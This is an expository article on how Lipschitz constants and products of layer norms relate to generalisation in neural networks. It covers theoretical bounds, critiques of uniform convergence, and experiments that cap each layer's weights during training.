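# Lipschitz constants and generalisation in neural networks: the evidence for layer-wise control and its limits

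## What a Lipschitz constant is and why it might matter for unseen data

A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. A neural network is a function with adjustable weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. A network that classifies photographs, for instance, takes in pixel values, outputs one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Its Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change when the pixels change slightly. Many researchers expect a network with a small constant to do better on photographs outside its training data, and some keep the constant small during training for that reason.

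### Definition

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, give the usual definition. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if some number $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y,$$

and the Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $L$. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, normally the Euclidean length. The function $3x$ has constant 3. The function $x^2$ has no constant on the whole number line, because its slope grows without limit, but on the interval from −1 to 1 it has constant 2.

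For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. With many inputs and outputs, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small step in the input gives approximately the resulting step in the output. The operator norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, so the norm of the Jacobian at a point is the greatest sensitivity there in any direction. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of that norm over all inputs. This is because each short piece of the straight line from $x$ to $y$ changes the output by at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of the piece, so the total change is at most that norm times the distance from $x$ to $y$. A tiny step from a point of near-maximal sensitivity, taken along the most stretched direction, comes arbitrarily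 close to this bound. Many networks have kinks where no derivative exists, but Rademacher's theorem guarantees that these points have zero volume, and the result still holds when they are left out.

The supremum in the global Lipschitz constant runs over every possible input, including pixel arrays that look nothing like a photograph. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore also consider an "effective" constant, which restricts the supremum to the region where the data lie and its neighbourhood. Local sensitivity, the norm of the Jacobian at particular data points, can be measured. Its largest value over a training set cannot exceed the effective constant, which cannot exceed the global one.

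### How the constants of layers combine

In a feed-forward network, each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Suppose the first layer has Lipschitz constant $k_1$ and the second $k_2$. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, their outputs from the first layer are at most $k_1 d$ apart, and their outputs from the second are at most $k_2 k_1 d$ apart. The product of the constants over all layers, called the product bound, is therefore an upper bound on the network's constant. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) warn in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that this product need not be the smallest valid constant for the network, even when each factor is the smallest for its own layer.

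Most layers have two parts. The first multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels when we subtract one output from another, so this part's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of $W$. For Euclidean length, that is the largest singular value of $W$, also called the spectral norm. Gouk and colleagues also use two other measures of length, for which the operator norm is the largest column sum or the largest row sum of absolute values.

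The second part is an activation function, which acts on each number separately. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope is 0 or 1, so it never moves two numbers further apart, and it contributes a factor of 1. The product bound for a plain ReLU network is therefore the product of the operator norms of the weight matrices. Some other activations contribute different factors. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

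Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add their input to the output of a branch $g$, giving $x + g(x)$. If the input moves by $d$, the first term moves by exactly $d$ and the second by at most $L(g)\,d$, so the block's constant is at most $1 + L(g)$. These bounds multiply across blocks, so ten blocks, each with a branch of constant 1, have a product bound of $2^{10} = 1024$. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, an operation called self-attention relates the parts of the input to one another. Luo and colleagues point out that standard self-attention has no finite global constant, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. A constant for a standard transformer can therefore only be defined within a limited region of inputs.

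### A two-layer example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, $f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, with

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest singular value of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, so the spectral norms are 3 and 2 and the product bound is 6. The outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Where both inputs are positive, the Jacobian is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, and its norm is 3. Elsewhere one or both entries are zero, so the true constant is 3, half the product bound.

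The discrepancy arises because the first matrix stretches the first coordinate most and the second matrix stretches the other one most, so no input step receives both stretches in full. Swapping the two entries of $W_2$ aligns these directions and raises the true constant to 6, while the product bound stays the same. Scaman and Virmaux point out that, for networks in general, the product bound is exact only if every activation layer maps the most stretched direction of one matrix onto that of the next, and that in practice these directions tend to be misaligned.

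The original network's global and local Lipschitz constants can also differ. If every data point has a negative first coordinate, the first output is zero throughout the region containing the data, and the Jacobian norm there is at most 2.

### Why nobody uses the exact value

A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of regions of its input space, so in principle one could avoid the product bound and compute the constant directly by finding the largest Jacobian norm across all the regions. In practice there are far too many to check, since a single hidden layer of 100 neurons can divide a ten-dimensional input space into about 19 trillion regions. A shortcut is unlikely, because Scaman and Virmaux proved that the exact computation is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. An algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the network would also solve a large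 family of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

Later work has ruled out most of the remaining ways to compute the constant efficiently. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a tight approximation for two common ways of measuring length. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the two-layer result to the whole family of $p$-norms and showed that visiting the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method. They also found that the problem is easy for networks restricted to convex functions when length is measured as a sum of absolute values. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) reports that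 the problem is still hard for these networks when length is Euclidean.

Outside toy problems, therefore, every study of "the Lipschitz constant" uses a substitute. The product bound is higher than the true value, and for trained networks the gap can be very large. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites overestimates by factors from a hundred to more than $10^{20}$. The largest Jacobian norm over a sample of points is lower than the true value. Some methods return an estimate that could be too high or too low. A finding about one substitute may not hold for another.

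### Gap, accuracy and margin

Performance on unseen data can mean test accuracy or the generalisation gap. Test accuracy is the share of unseen examples that the network classifies correctly, and test error is the share it misclassifies. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, so test error equals training error plus the gap.

A classifier can have no gap between its training error and its error on new data, yet be no more accurate than guessing. Suppose it gives every image the same scores, with "cat" always highest. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, the smallest possible, and with ten equally common classes it is wrong on 90% of the training images and 90% of new ones. The gap is zero because the function was chosen without using the data, not because it is smooth. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that any function fixed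 before the data arrive has, on average, the same error on the training sample as on the population. This is true even of a wildly oscillating function. A gap arises because training uses the examples to choose the function.

Hardt and Recht also describe the opposite case. Researchers replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained an ordinary network on the result. The network fitted the training set completely and had a test error of 90%, the same as the constant classifier, but its gap between training and test error was 90 percentage points instead of zero.

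If all the networks in a comparison fit their training data perfectly, ranking them by generalisation gap gives the same order as ranking them by test error. The two rankings can differ once a constraint on the Lipschitz constant makes the training data harder to fit. If a cap on the constant shrinks the gap from 10 percentage points to 5 but raises the training error from 0% to 6%, the test error rises from 10% to 11%.

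The last basic term is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the prediction is right and large when the prediction is clear-cut. A Lipschitz constant means little without the margin, because multiplying the final weight matrix (and any vector added after it) by ten makes the constant and all the margins ten times larger without changing any prediction. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) found that the product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, and that dividing the product by the margin removed this growth.

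### Why a small constant might help

A small Lipschitz constant may help on unseen data because a slowly varying function cannot change much between a training point and a nearby test point. Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant 2 and classifies a training photograph correctly with margin 1. A new photograph at distance 0.2 has a score vector at most 0.4 away. The difference between any two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 0.4$, or about 0.57. This is less than the margin, so the network gives the new photograph the same label, which is correct if it shows the same kind of object. Gouk and colleagues describe functions that vary more slowly as simpler, and say that simpler functions generalise better.

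The argument holds only if the test point is close to a training point and shares its label. The constant can also be too small, as Khromov and Singh note, because a function whose constant is near zero over the whole input space is essentially useless. And the constant measures how sensitive the network is, not whether its predictions are correct. Gonon (2026), in *Proxies for Generalization*, tested this in a setting small enough for exact calculation. The inputs were numbers between −1 and 1, the true label was the number's sign, and a varying share of the training labels was random. Across these noise levels, the exact Lipschitz constant had an average correlation of 0.49 with the generalisation gap, while the length of the region where the network predicted the wrong sign had a correlation of 0.88. Even 0.49 may overstate how well the constant predicts the gap, since more label noise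 forces the network to oscillate more and also widens the gap.

### Prediction and control

Researchers make two claims about the Lipschitz constant. The first is that it predicts the generalisation gap, so that among several trained networks, those with smaller constants (usually after division by the margin) will have smaller gaps. A number used this way, and computed without test data, is called a generalisation measure. Bartlett and colleagues provided early evidence for this claim when they trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on true and on random labels and found that the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the gap.

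The second claim is that constraining the Lipschitz constant during training yields a better network. Gouk and colleagues start from this assumption. Their method, layer-wise projection, checks each weight matrix after every training step and, if its operator norm exceeds a set limit, shrinks the matrix until the norm equals that limit.

A correlation between the Lipschitz constant and the generalisation gap does not show that lowering the constant will narrow the gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) explains why. A setting such as the width of the network may affect both, in which case they will correlate even though lowering the constant does nothing for the gap. A constraint that fails to narrow the gap does not refute the measure either, because the constraint may have made training harder, or the training algorithm may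 already have been keeping the constant low, leaving little to gain. Even a constraint that narrows the gap is ambiguous evidence, because capping the weights also changes the scale of the scores and the course of training.

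## The case from theory: error bounds that grow with the product of layer norms

The theoretical case for small Lipschitz constants rests on generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far test error can exceed training error. It holds with high probability over the draw of the training data and has the form

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \text{penalty}.$$

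The penalty depends on how many different functions training could have chosen.

Older bounds measured this freedom by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with $D$ layers of $h$ neurons each, the VC dimension is roughly $D^2h^2$, the depth times the number of weights. With $n$ training examples, the penalty is about $Dh/\sqrt{n}$. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, and the penalty then exceeds 1, the largest possible error rate. A more basic problem, as Bartlett and colleagues point out, is that if a network can fit every labelling of its training set, counting labellings cannot distinguish the functions it can compute from the collection of all possible functions.

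### The size of the weights instead of their number

Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, replaced the count with a measure of magnitude. The result appeared at a conference in 1996 and in full in 1998. It concerns networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within a fixed range, and it assumes that the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most $A$. The number of units can be as large as one likes. For $p$ inputs and $D$ layers, the penalty is then of the order of

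$$(cA)^{D(D+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. In place of the ordinary training error, the bound uses the share of training examples that the network fails to classify correctly by a clear margin.

The proof uses a version of the VC dimension that counts a labelling only if the functions can produce it by a fixed margin. A two-layer network with unlimited units can label any number of points in any way, so its VC dimension is infinite. If its weights are small, however, it can produce every labelling by a fixed margin for only a limited number of points. Bartlett explains that small weights keep each sigmoid in the nearly straight part of its curve, so the network behaves much like a linear one. The theorem gave a reason for two practices already in use, weight decay (which penalises large weights during training) and early stopping.

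Each row of a weight matrix holds the weights entering one unit, so the limit $A$ caps the largest row sum of absolute values, which is an operator norm. But the factor grows much faster with depth than the product of the layer norms does. With $A = 2$, five layers and $c$ set to 1, the factor is $2^{15} = 32{,}768$, whereas the product of the five norms is at most 32.

### The spectrally normalised margin bound

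In 2017 Bartlett and colleagues brought the dependence down to one factor per layer. Take a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_D$ and no added vectors, and inputs of length at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, every choice of weights and every $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

$$\text{test error} \le \hat{R}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

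$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{D}\|W_i\|_2\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\|W_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the width. The quantity $R$ is the spectral complexity.

The term $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with margin $\gamma$ or less. A larger $\gamma$ raises this term and lowers the penalty. Because the theorem covers every $\gamma$ at once, we can wait until after training to choose the $\gamma$ that best balances the two.

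The first bracket in $R$, the product of spectral norms, is the product bound.

The second bracket corrects for how much each layer has learned. The reference matrix $M_i$ is fixed without looking at the data and can be zero or, for residual networks, the identity. The norm with subscript 2,1 adds up the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all neurons in the layer. With a zero reference, its ratio to the spectral norm lies between 1, when a single neuron has any weights, and $h$, when the matrix is a rotation, which stretches nothing. Two networks with the same product of spectral norms can therefore have penalties that differ by a factor of up to $h$. The choice of reference also matters, because a layer that copies its input unchanged has the maximal ratio $h$ against a zero reference and a ratio of 0 against the identity.

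Dividing by $\gamma$ removes the effect of rescaling the last weight matrix (exactly, when the reference is zero). *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses such rescaling to show that a bound with the margin but without the norms cannot be valid, because it could make the margins arbitrarily large, and so drive the penalty towards zero, without changing any prediction.

The factor $\sqrt{n}$ halves the penalty for every fourfold increase in data, provided that the norms and margins stay the same.

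Bartlett and colleagues call the product the network's Lipschitz constant, and *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) treats it as such. The product is only an upper bound on that constant, and the theorem does not hold if the true constant replaces it. Limiting the true constant alone gives guarantees that weaken quickly as the input dimension grows.

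### How the proof works

The proof measures how much freedom the given norms leave by counting the meaningfully different functions that networks with those norms can compute. It counts them with a cover at scale $\varepsilon$, which is a finite list of functions such that every network in the family agrees with some function on the list to within $\varepsilon$ on the training inputs.

The argument begins with a single layer. Maurey's lemma shows that any point in the convex hull of a set of building blocks is close to a plain average of $k$ of them, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. If a weight matrix has a 2,1 norm of at most $a$ and the data has total size $b$, approximating their product to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $k = a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2$ blocks. The logarithm of the number of possible averages is therefore about $a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2$ times a logarithm of the matrix's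 dimensions.

The next step is to go through the layers in sequence and replace each layer's matrix with its nearest list member. Each replacement introduces a small error, which each later layer can magnify by at most its spectral norm. The earlier layers determine how large the data can be when it reaches the layer being replaced. Each layer's contribution therefore contains the spectral norms of all the other layers, which is why the full product appears. The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the permitted error among the layers to make the total list as short as possible.

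The last step turns the length of the list into a penalty. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a family can match a random sequence of plus and minus signs on the training inputs. A family with short covers matches random signs poorly, and a standard integral over all scales $\varepsilon$ quantifies this. The division by $\gamma$ enters at this step because the proof replaces the all-or-nothing error count with a loss that rises from 0 to 1 as the margin falls from $\gamma$ to 0.

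Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the Rademacher complexity of the family of ReLU networks whose product of spectral norms is at most $r$ grows at least in proportion to $r$. No analysis of the whole family can therefore avoid the product. This lower bound does not contain the correction factor, and it does not settle whether an individual network with a large product but a small true Lipschitz constant generalises badly.

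### What later versions replace

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound by adding noise to the weights. PAC-Bayesian theorems apply to a randomised network, described by a probability distribution over weights. The penalty depends on how far this distribution lies from a "prior" distribution fixed before the data arrive. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the prior is a Gaussian of the same spread centred on zero, that distance is the sum of all squared weights divided by $2\sigma^2$. More noise therefore means a smaller penalty, but the noise must not move any output by more than a quarter of the margin. The key lemma concerns small disturbances of the weight matrices. Let $P$ be the product of spectral norms, and let $u_i$ be the spectral norm of the disturbance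 to layer $i$ as a fraction of that layer's own spectral norm. If every $u_i$ is at most $1/D$, the output changes by at most

$$e\,B\,P\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_D).$$

A network with a large product tolerates little noise, and its penalty is large. The final bound keeps the product, and the correction factor becomes $D\sqrt{h}\,\big(\sum_i \|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_2^2\big)^{1/2}$, where the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised bound of Bartlett and colleagues is always at least as good, but their own proof is much shorter and makes the product's role clear. In both proofs, the product bounds how much a disturbance inside the network can grow on its way to the output. Neither proof uses the intuitive argument that a test point lies close to a training point and so gets a similar score.

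Other bounds use the product of Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms. In 2015, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved a bound with a penalty proportional to $2^D\prod_i\|W_i\|_F$. Their proof removed the layers one at a time, and each step introduced a factor of 2, which produced the $2^D$. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, removed the layers inside a logarithm, where the factors of 2 add up instead of multiplying, and so replaced $2^D$ with $\sqrt{D}$.

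Golowich and colleagues then removed the explicit dependence on depth. A matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm, and the two are equal only when the matrix has rank one, meaning that its output is determined by a single number. If the product of Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of spectral norms, a very deep network must contain a layer close to rank one. One can then approximate the network by a shallow network followed by a function of one variable. The resulting penalty contains neither depth nor width, but it shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. They call the assumption of bounded norm products "quite restrictive in practice", since Frobenius norms of 2 in every layer still give a factor of $2^D$. They also prove that limits on the spectral norms alone can never give a bound that is independent of network size. *Initialization-Dependent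 Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves a size-independent bound that uses the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and the spectral norms of the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has four layers of width 900, and each layer's weight matrix has spectral norm 3 and Frobenius norm 15. The weight is spread evenly over the neurons, so each matrix has a 2,1 norm of $\sqrt{900}\times 15 = 450$. There are 40,000 training images, each with Euclidean norm at most 10, and the network classifies nearly all of them with a margin above 10.

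The product of spectral norms is $3^4 = 81$. The ratio of the 2,1 norm to the spectral norm is 150, so the correction factor with zero references is $(4\times150^{2/3})^{3/2} = 8\times150 = 1200$. The penalty, without constants and logarithms, is

$$\frac{10}{10\times\sqrt{40{,}000}}\times 81\times 1200 = 486.$$

The other bounds give the following values for the same network.

| Bound | Factor that stands for the layers | Penalty |
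|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | $Dh$ | 18 |
| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | $2^D\prod\|W_i\|_F$ | 4,050 |
| Golowich and colleagues | $\sqrt{D}\prod\|W_i\|_F$ | 506 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | spectral product × Frobenius correction | 486 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | spectral product × 2,1 correction | 486 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so all five bounds are vacuous, meaning they rule nothing out. Counting the weights gives the smallest bound. Reducing the bound of 486 to 1 would take about 9.4 billion training images if the norms and margins stayed the same.

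Smaller spectral norms alone would not bring the penalty below 1 in this example. The length of the output never exceeds $B$ times the product of spectral norms. If this limit is less than $\gamma/2$, no training example can reach margin $\gamma$, and $\hat{R}_\gamma$ equals 1. The ratio of the limit to $\gamma$ therefore cannot usefully fall below one half, which leaves a penalty of at least 3. The correction factor would have to shrink too, for instance because a few directions came to dominate each matrix.

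Other kinds of bound do fall below 1. Dziugaite and Roy computed one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by numerically optimising the noise in a PAC-Bayesian theorem. Zhou and co-authors computed one for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These guarantees apply to a randomised or compressed version of the trained network, not to the network itself.

### Separating real from random labels

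Bartlett and colleagues also used their theorem to compare tasks. They divided the margin of each training example by the spectral complexity and the scale of the data, then compared the resulting distributions. They trained AlexNet without weight decay or any other regularisation, using plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The raw margins on CIFAR-10 looked much the same whether the labels were real or random, but after the division, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller.

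The normalised margins also reflected the difficulty of other tasks. They were far larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, a harder task. For CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, they were about as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the network's high test error on CIFAR-100. Replacing the 2,1 norm in the correction factor with other norms made a negligible difference.

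This is good evidence that the quantity responds to the difficulty of what the network has learned, but it is a coarse test of whether the quantity predicts generalisation. A network that has memorised random labels differs from an ordinary one in nearly every respect, so many quantities could be used to tell them apart. Ranking networks that have all fitted the same real labels is harder. The experiment offers no support for control, because weight decay at various strengths did not visibly improve the normalised margins. Bartlett and colleagues left the design of a regulariser that would improve them as an open problem.

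### Bounds that grow while the error falls

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, raised a more serious objection than vacuousness. More training data reduces test error, so a bound that explains generalisation should fall at a similar rate. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of width 1024 on MNIST subsets of increasing size, updating the weights after every example. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when the network classified 99% of its training data with a margin of at least 10.

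As the number of training examples $n$ increased, test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, which more than cancelled the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator of the bounds. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues therefore grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With sixteen times as much data, test error fell to about 30% of its original value and the bounds rose more than sixfold, even though both used the initial weights as reference matrices, which should have made them tighter.

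The result depends on the training set-up. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$, more slowly than test error, which fell as $n^{-0.44}$. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, the bounds stayed almost constant. But at widths of 128 and 2000, they grew even faster than at 1024. Using the median training margin for $\gamma$ slowed the growth only to $n^{0.48}$.

Nagarajan and Kolter blame the method of proof, uniform convergence, which requires the training and test errors to be close for every function that training might produce. They construct a linear classifier for inputs with a few informative coordinates and a very large number of noisy ones. Training gives it the right weights on the informative coordinates but also adds in the noise from every training example. This stored noise has almost no effect on new inputs, and the classifier is nearly always right.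 Reversing the noise in every training example gives a set that is just as likely a sample as the original, yet the classifier gets all of it wrong. A uniform bound must cover such sets, so it has to allow a gap of nearly 1 between training and test error, even when restricted to the accurate classifiers that training actually produces. They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1000 dimensions.

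As an exception to their proof, Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation. Layer-wise projection is one such regulariser. If every spectral norm has a fixed cap, the product cannot grow with the data, although the margins may shrink and the correction factor may rise. The experiments are therefore evidence against the product as an explanation of how unconstrained networks generalise, but they do not show what happens when the product is constrained.

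### Whether a vacuous bound can still rank networks

Defenders of these bounds can reply that the bounds only need to rank networks correctly. Worst-case proofs introduce large factors at many steps. If those factors are similar for all the networks compared, they do not affect the order, and a network with a penalty of 486 may still generalise better than one with a penalty of 900. Bartlett and colleagues, for example, used their bound to compare margin distributions rather than to certify an error rate.

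The reply addresses the charge of vacuousness but only part of Nagarajan and Kolter's criticism. Growth with $n$ doesn't affect how the bounds rank networks trained on the same set. But Nagarajan and Kolter also varied the batch size with the training set fixed at 16,384 examples. Smaller batches gave slightly lower test error but bounds about two orders of magnitude higher, so the bounds ranked these networks in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues later examined whether the bounds usually get the order right, using thousands of trained networks.

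### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to keep the full product of layer norms out of the bound. *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the test error of a network that fits its training data perfectly. The bound multiplies two squared quantities: the Lipschitz constant of everything after the first weight matrix (or 1, if that is larger), and a distance from the test examples to their nearest training examples, measured after the first matrix is applied. When there are no more training examples than input dimensions, the paper gives explicit weights that achieve zero training loss. Every matrix after the first then has spectral norm 1, so the product of their norms is 1 at any depth. On MNIST, the bound was within 22% of the true test error on average.

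That is far tighter than anything in the table above, but for a more limited problem. The later layers of the constructed network copy their input forward, so they don't change what it computes. MNIST images have 784 pixels, which limits the construction to 784 of the 60,000 available training examples. The distance in the bound also depends on the test inputs and their labels, whereas a generalisation measure must be computable without the test data.

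Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, cut the network at a layer of one's choice and look at the vectors that this layer produces, called embeddings. The main term of their bound on the generalisation gap is

$$\bar{L}_k\,C_k\,n^{-1/d_k},$$

where $d_k$ is the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings at layer $k$, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, and $C_k$ depends on the data. The factor $\bar{L}_k$ combines the Lipschitz constant of the layers after $k$ with that of the best possible predictor from the same embeddings. If one cuts at the output, no layers remain and the network's own constant becomes 1. Dimension then does most of the work, and the dependence on it is steep: with $d_k = 10$, halving this term takes about a thousand times as much data.

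Yu and colleagues avoid the product partly by solving a different problem, in which the trained network is fixed. Their theorem does not account for how training chose that network, whereas the penalties of Bartlett and colleagues do. They also estimate the dimension from held-out examples, and anyone with labelled held-out examples can measure the test error directly.

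## The case from experiment: capping each layer's weights during training

Nagarajan and Kolter studied networks whose layer norms could grow freely. Gouk and colleagues tested whether stopping this growth with layer-wise projection improves accuracy on new data, and reported their experiments in a 2018 preprint and a 2021 journal article. The training set-ups and the size of the gains differ between the two, so it matters which one a figure comes from.

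### The projection step

After each batch of training examples, the training algorithm, or optimiser, adjusts the weights to lower the loss (a smooth measure of error). Layer-wise projection then replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\pi(W,\lambda)=\frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|/\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the limit. If the norm is below the limit, the denominator is 1 and the matrix stays as it was. If the norm is 6 and the limit is 2, the denominator is 3 and every weight shrinks to a third of its value. Training then continues from the new weights.

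Rescaling the whole matrix to meet the limit shrinks every singular value, including those already within the limit. Clipping lowers only the singular values above it. For example, if a diagonal matrix has entries 6 and 1 and the limit is 2, rescaling gives entries 2 and 1/3, while clipping gives 2 and 1. Both results have spectral norm 2.

The two results are equally far from the original matrix in operator norm, at distance 4, but clipping is slightly closer in Frobenius norm, at 4 against 4.06. The Frobenius distance matters in theory because the standard proof that projected gradient methods converge requires the closest matrix in that norm. Gouk and colleagues acknowledge that their projection does not satisfy this condition. They saw no harm from this in practice, and suggest that this is probably because the usual optimisers for deep networks already disregard the conditions for convergence.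 Rescaling also takes much less computation, since it needs only the largest singular value, while clipping needs all the singular values above the limit and their directions.

### Measuring the norm of a layer

Gouk and colleagues use three operator norms. The 1-norm (the largest column sum) and the infinity-norm (the largest row sum) each take only one pass through the weights to compute, while the spectral norm takes more computation.

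Image classifiers add a complication because most of their layers are convolutions, which slide small filters across the image. A convolution is a linear operation, so it has a matrix, but that matrix can be very large. For a layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels at a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, it is 65,536 by 65,536. The same few filter coefficients recur in every row and column, so the row and column sums can be computed directly from the sums of the absolute values of the filter coefficients.

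Gouk and colleagues estimate the spectral norm with the power method, which starts with a random vector $x$ and repeatedly multiplies it by $W$ and then by the transpose $W^\top$. Each round amplifies the most stretched direction relative to the others, so $x$ gradually turns towards that direction and $\|Wx\|/\|x\|$ approaches the spectral norm. For a convolution, they can do these multiplications by running the layer forwards and then backwards, without building the matrix.

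The power method never overestimates the spectral norm, which is the largest value that the ratio $\|Wx\|/\|x\|$ can take. A vector that has not yet reached the most stretched direction gives a smaller value, so a matrix can pass the check while its true norm is above the limit. In the preprint, Gouk and colleagues ran a single round per training step. When they later ran the method to convergence on a network with a limit of 4, they found that some layers exceeded that limit. The method converges most slowly when the two largest singular values are almost equal.

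Capping the weights adds a modest amount of computation. On one graphics processor, each pass through the training data took 40 seconds without a cap, 42 seconds with a cap on either of the sum norms, and 52 seconds with a cap on the spectral norm.

### Batch normalisation

Many image networks have a batch normalisation layer after each convolution. This layer subtracts the batch mean from each activation, divides by the batch standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned shift. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of $|\gamma_i|$ to the corresponding standard deviation.

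Capping only the weight matrices does not restrict a network with batch normalisation. If the projection halves the weights of a convolution, the standard deviation of its outputs also halves, so the Lipschitz constant of the batch normalisation layer doubles and the combined function does not change. Gouk and colleagues therefore apply the projection to the scales $\gamma_i$ as well. They use a running average of the standard deviation because the values from single batches are noisy.

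*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) observed this compensation during training. The norm of the batch normalisation layer grew larger as the convolution's spectral norm was clipped more tightly. The paper proposes clipping the combined operation of the two layers, which avoids the looseness of a product bound.

### How large a constant the limits allow

If the Lipschitz constant of each of $d$ layers is capped at $\lambda$, the network's constant is at most $\lambda^d$. VGG19, an image classifier that Gouk and colleagues used in many of their tests, is a plain stack of 19 layers with weights. A cap of 2 per layer permits a constant of $2^{19} = 524{,}288$, excluding any batch normalisation layers, so two images 0.01 apart could have score vectors more than 5,000 apart. A cap of 4 permits a constant of about 275 billion.

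Such a cap guarantees nothing useful about new data, unlike the much stricter designs that hold every layer's constant to 1. At these values, the intuitive argument from nearby training points does not apply, and the generalisation bounds remain vacuous. The network's true constant may be far below the product of its layers' constants, and the caps do lower that product relative to ordinary training. In the journal version, every variant of the method greatly reduced the constant of each layer of VGG19. But only experiments can show whether lowering one very large bound to another improves accuracy.

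### A sine wave with a ripple

The preprint begins with a problem small enough to plot. Gouk and colleagues drew 1,000 numbers between −5 and 5 and labelled them with the function

$$f(x) = \sin(x) + \tfrac{1}{5}\cos(19x),$$

a slow wave with a small, fast ripple on top. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, using all three norms and a range of limits.

With a limit of 1, the networks did not fit even the slow wave. At somewhat higher limits they fitted the slow wave but not the ripple, and at still higher limits they fitted both. The limit thus controls how much rapid variation a network can learn. The experiment does not show that this control improves predictions on new data. The ripple is part of the function that generated the labels rather than noise, so a network that leaves it out makes larger errors on new points than one that learns it.

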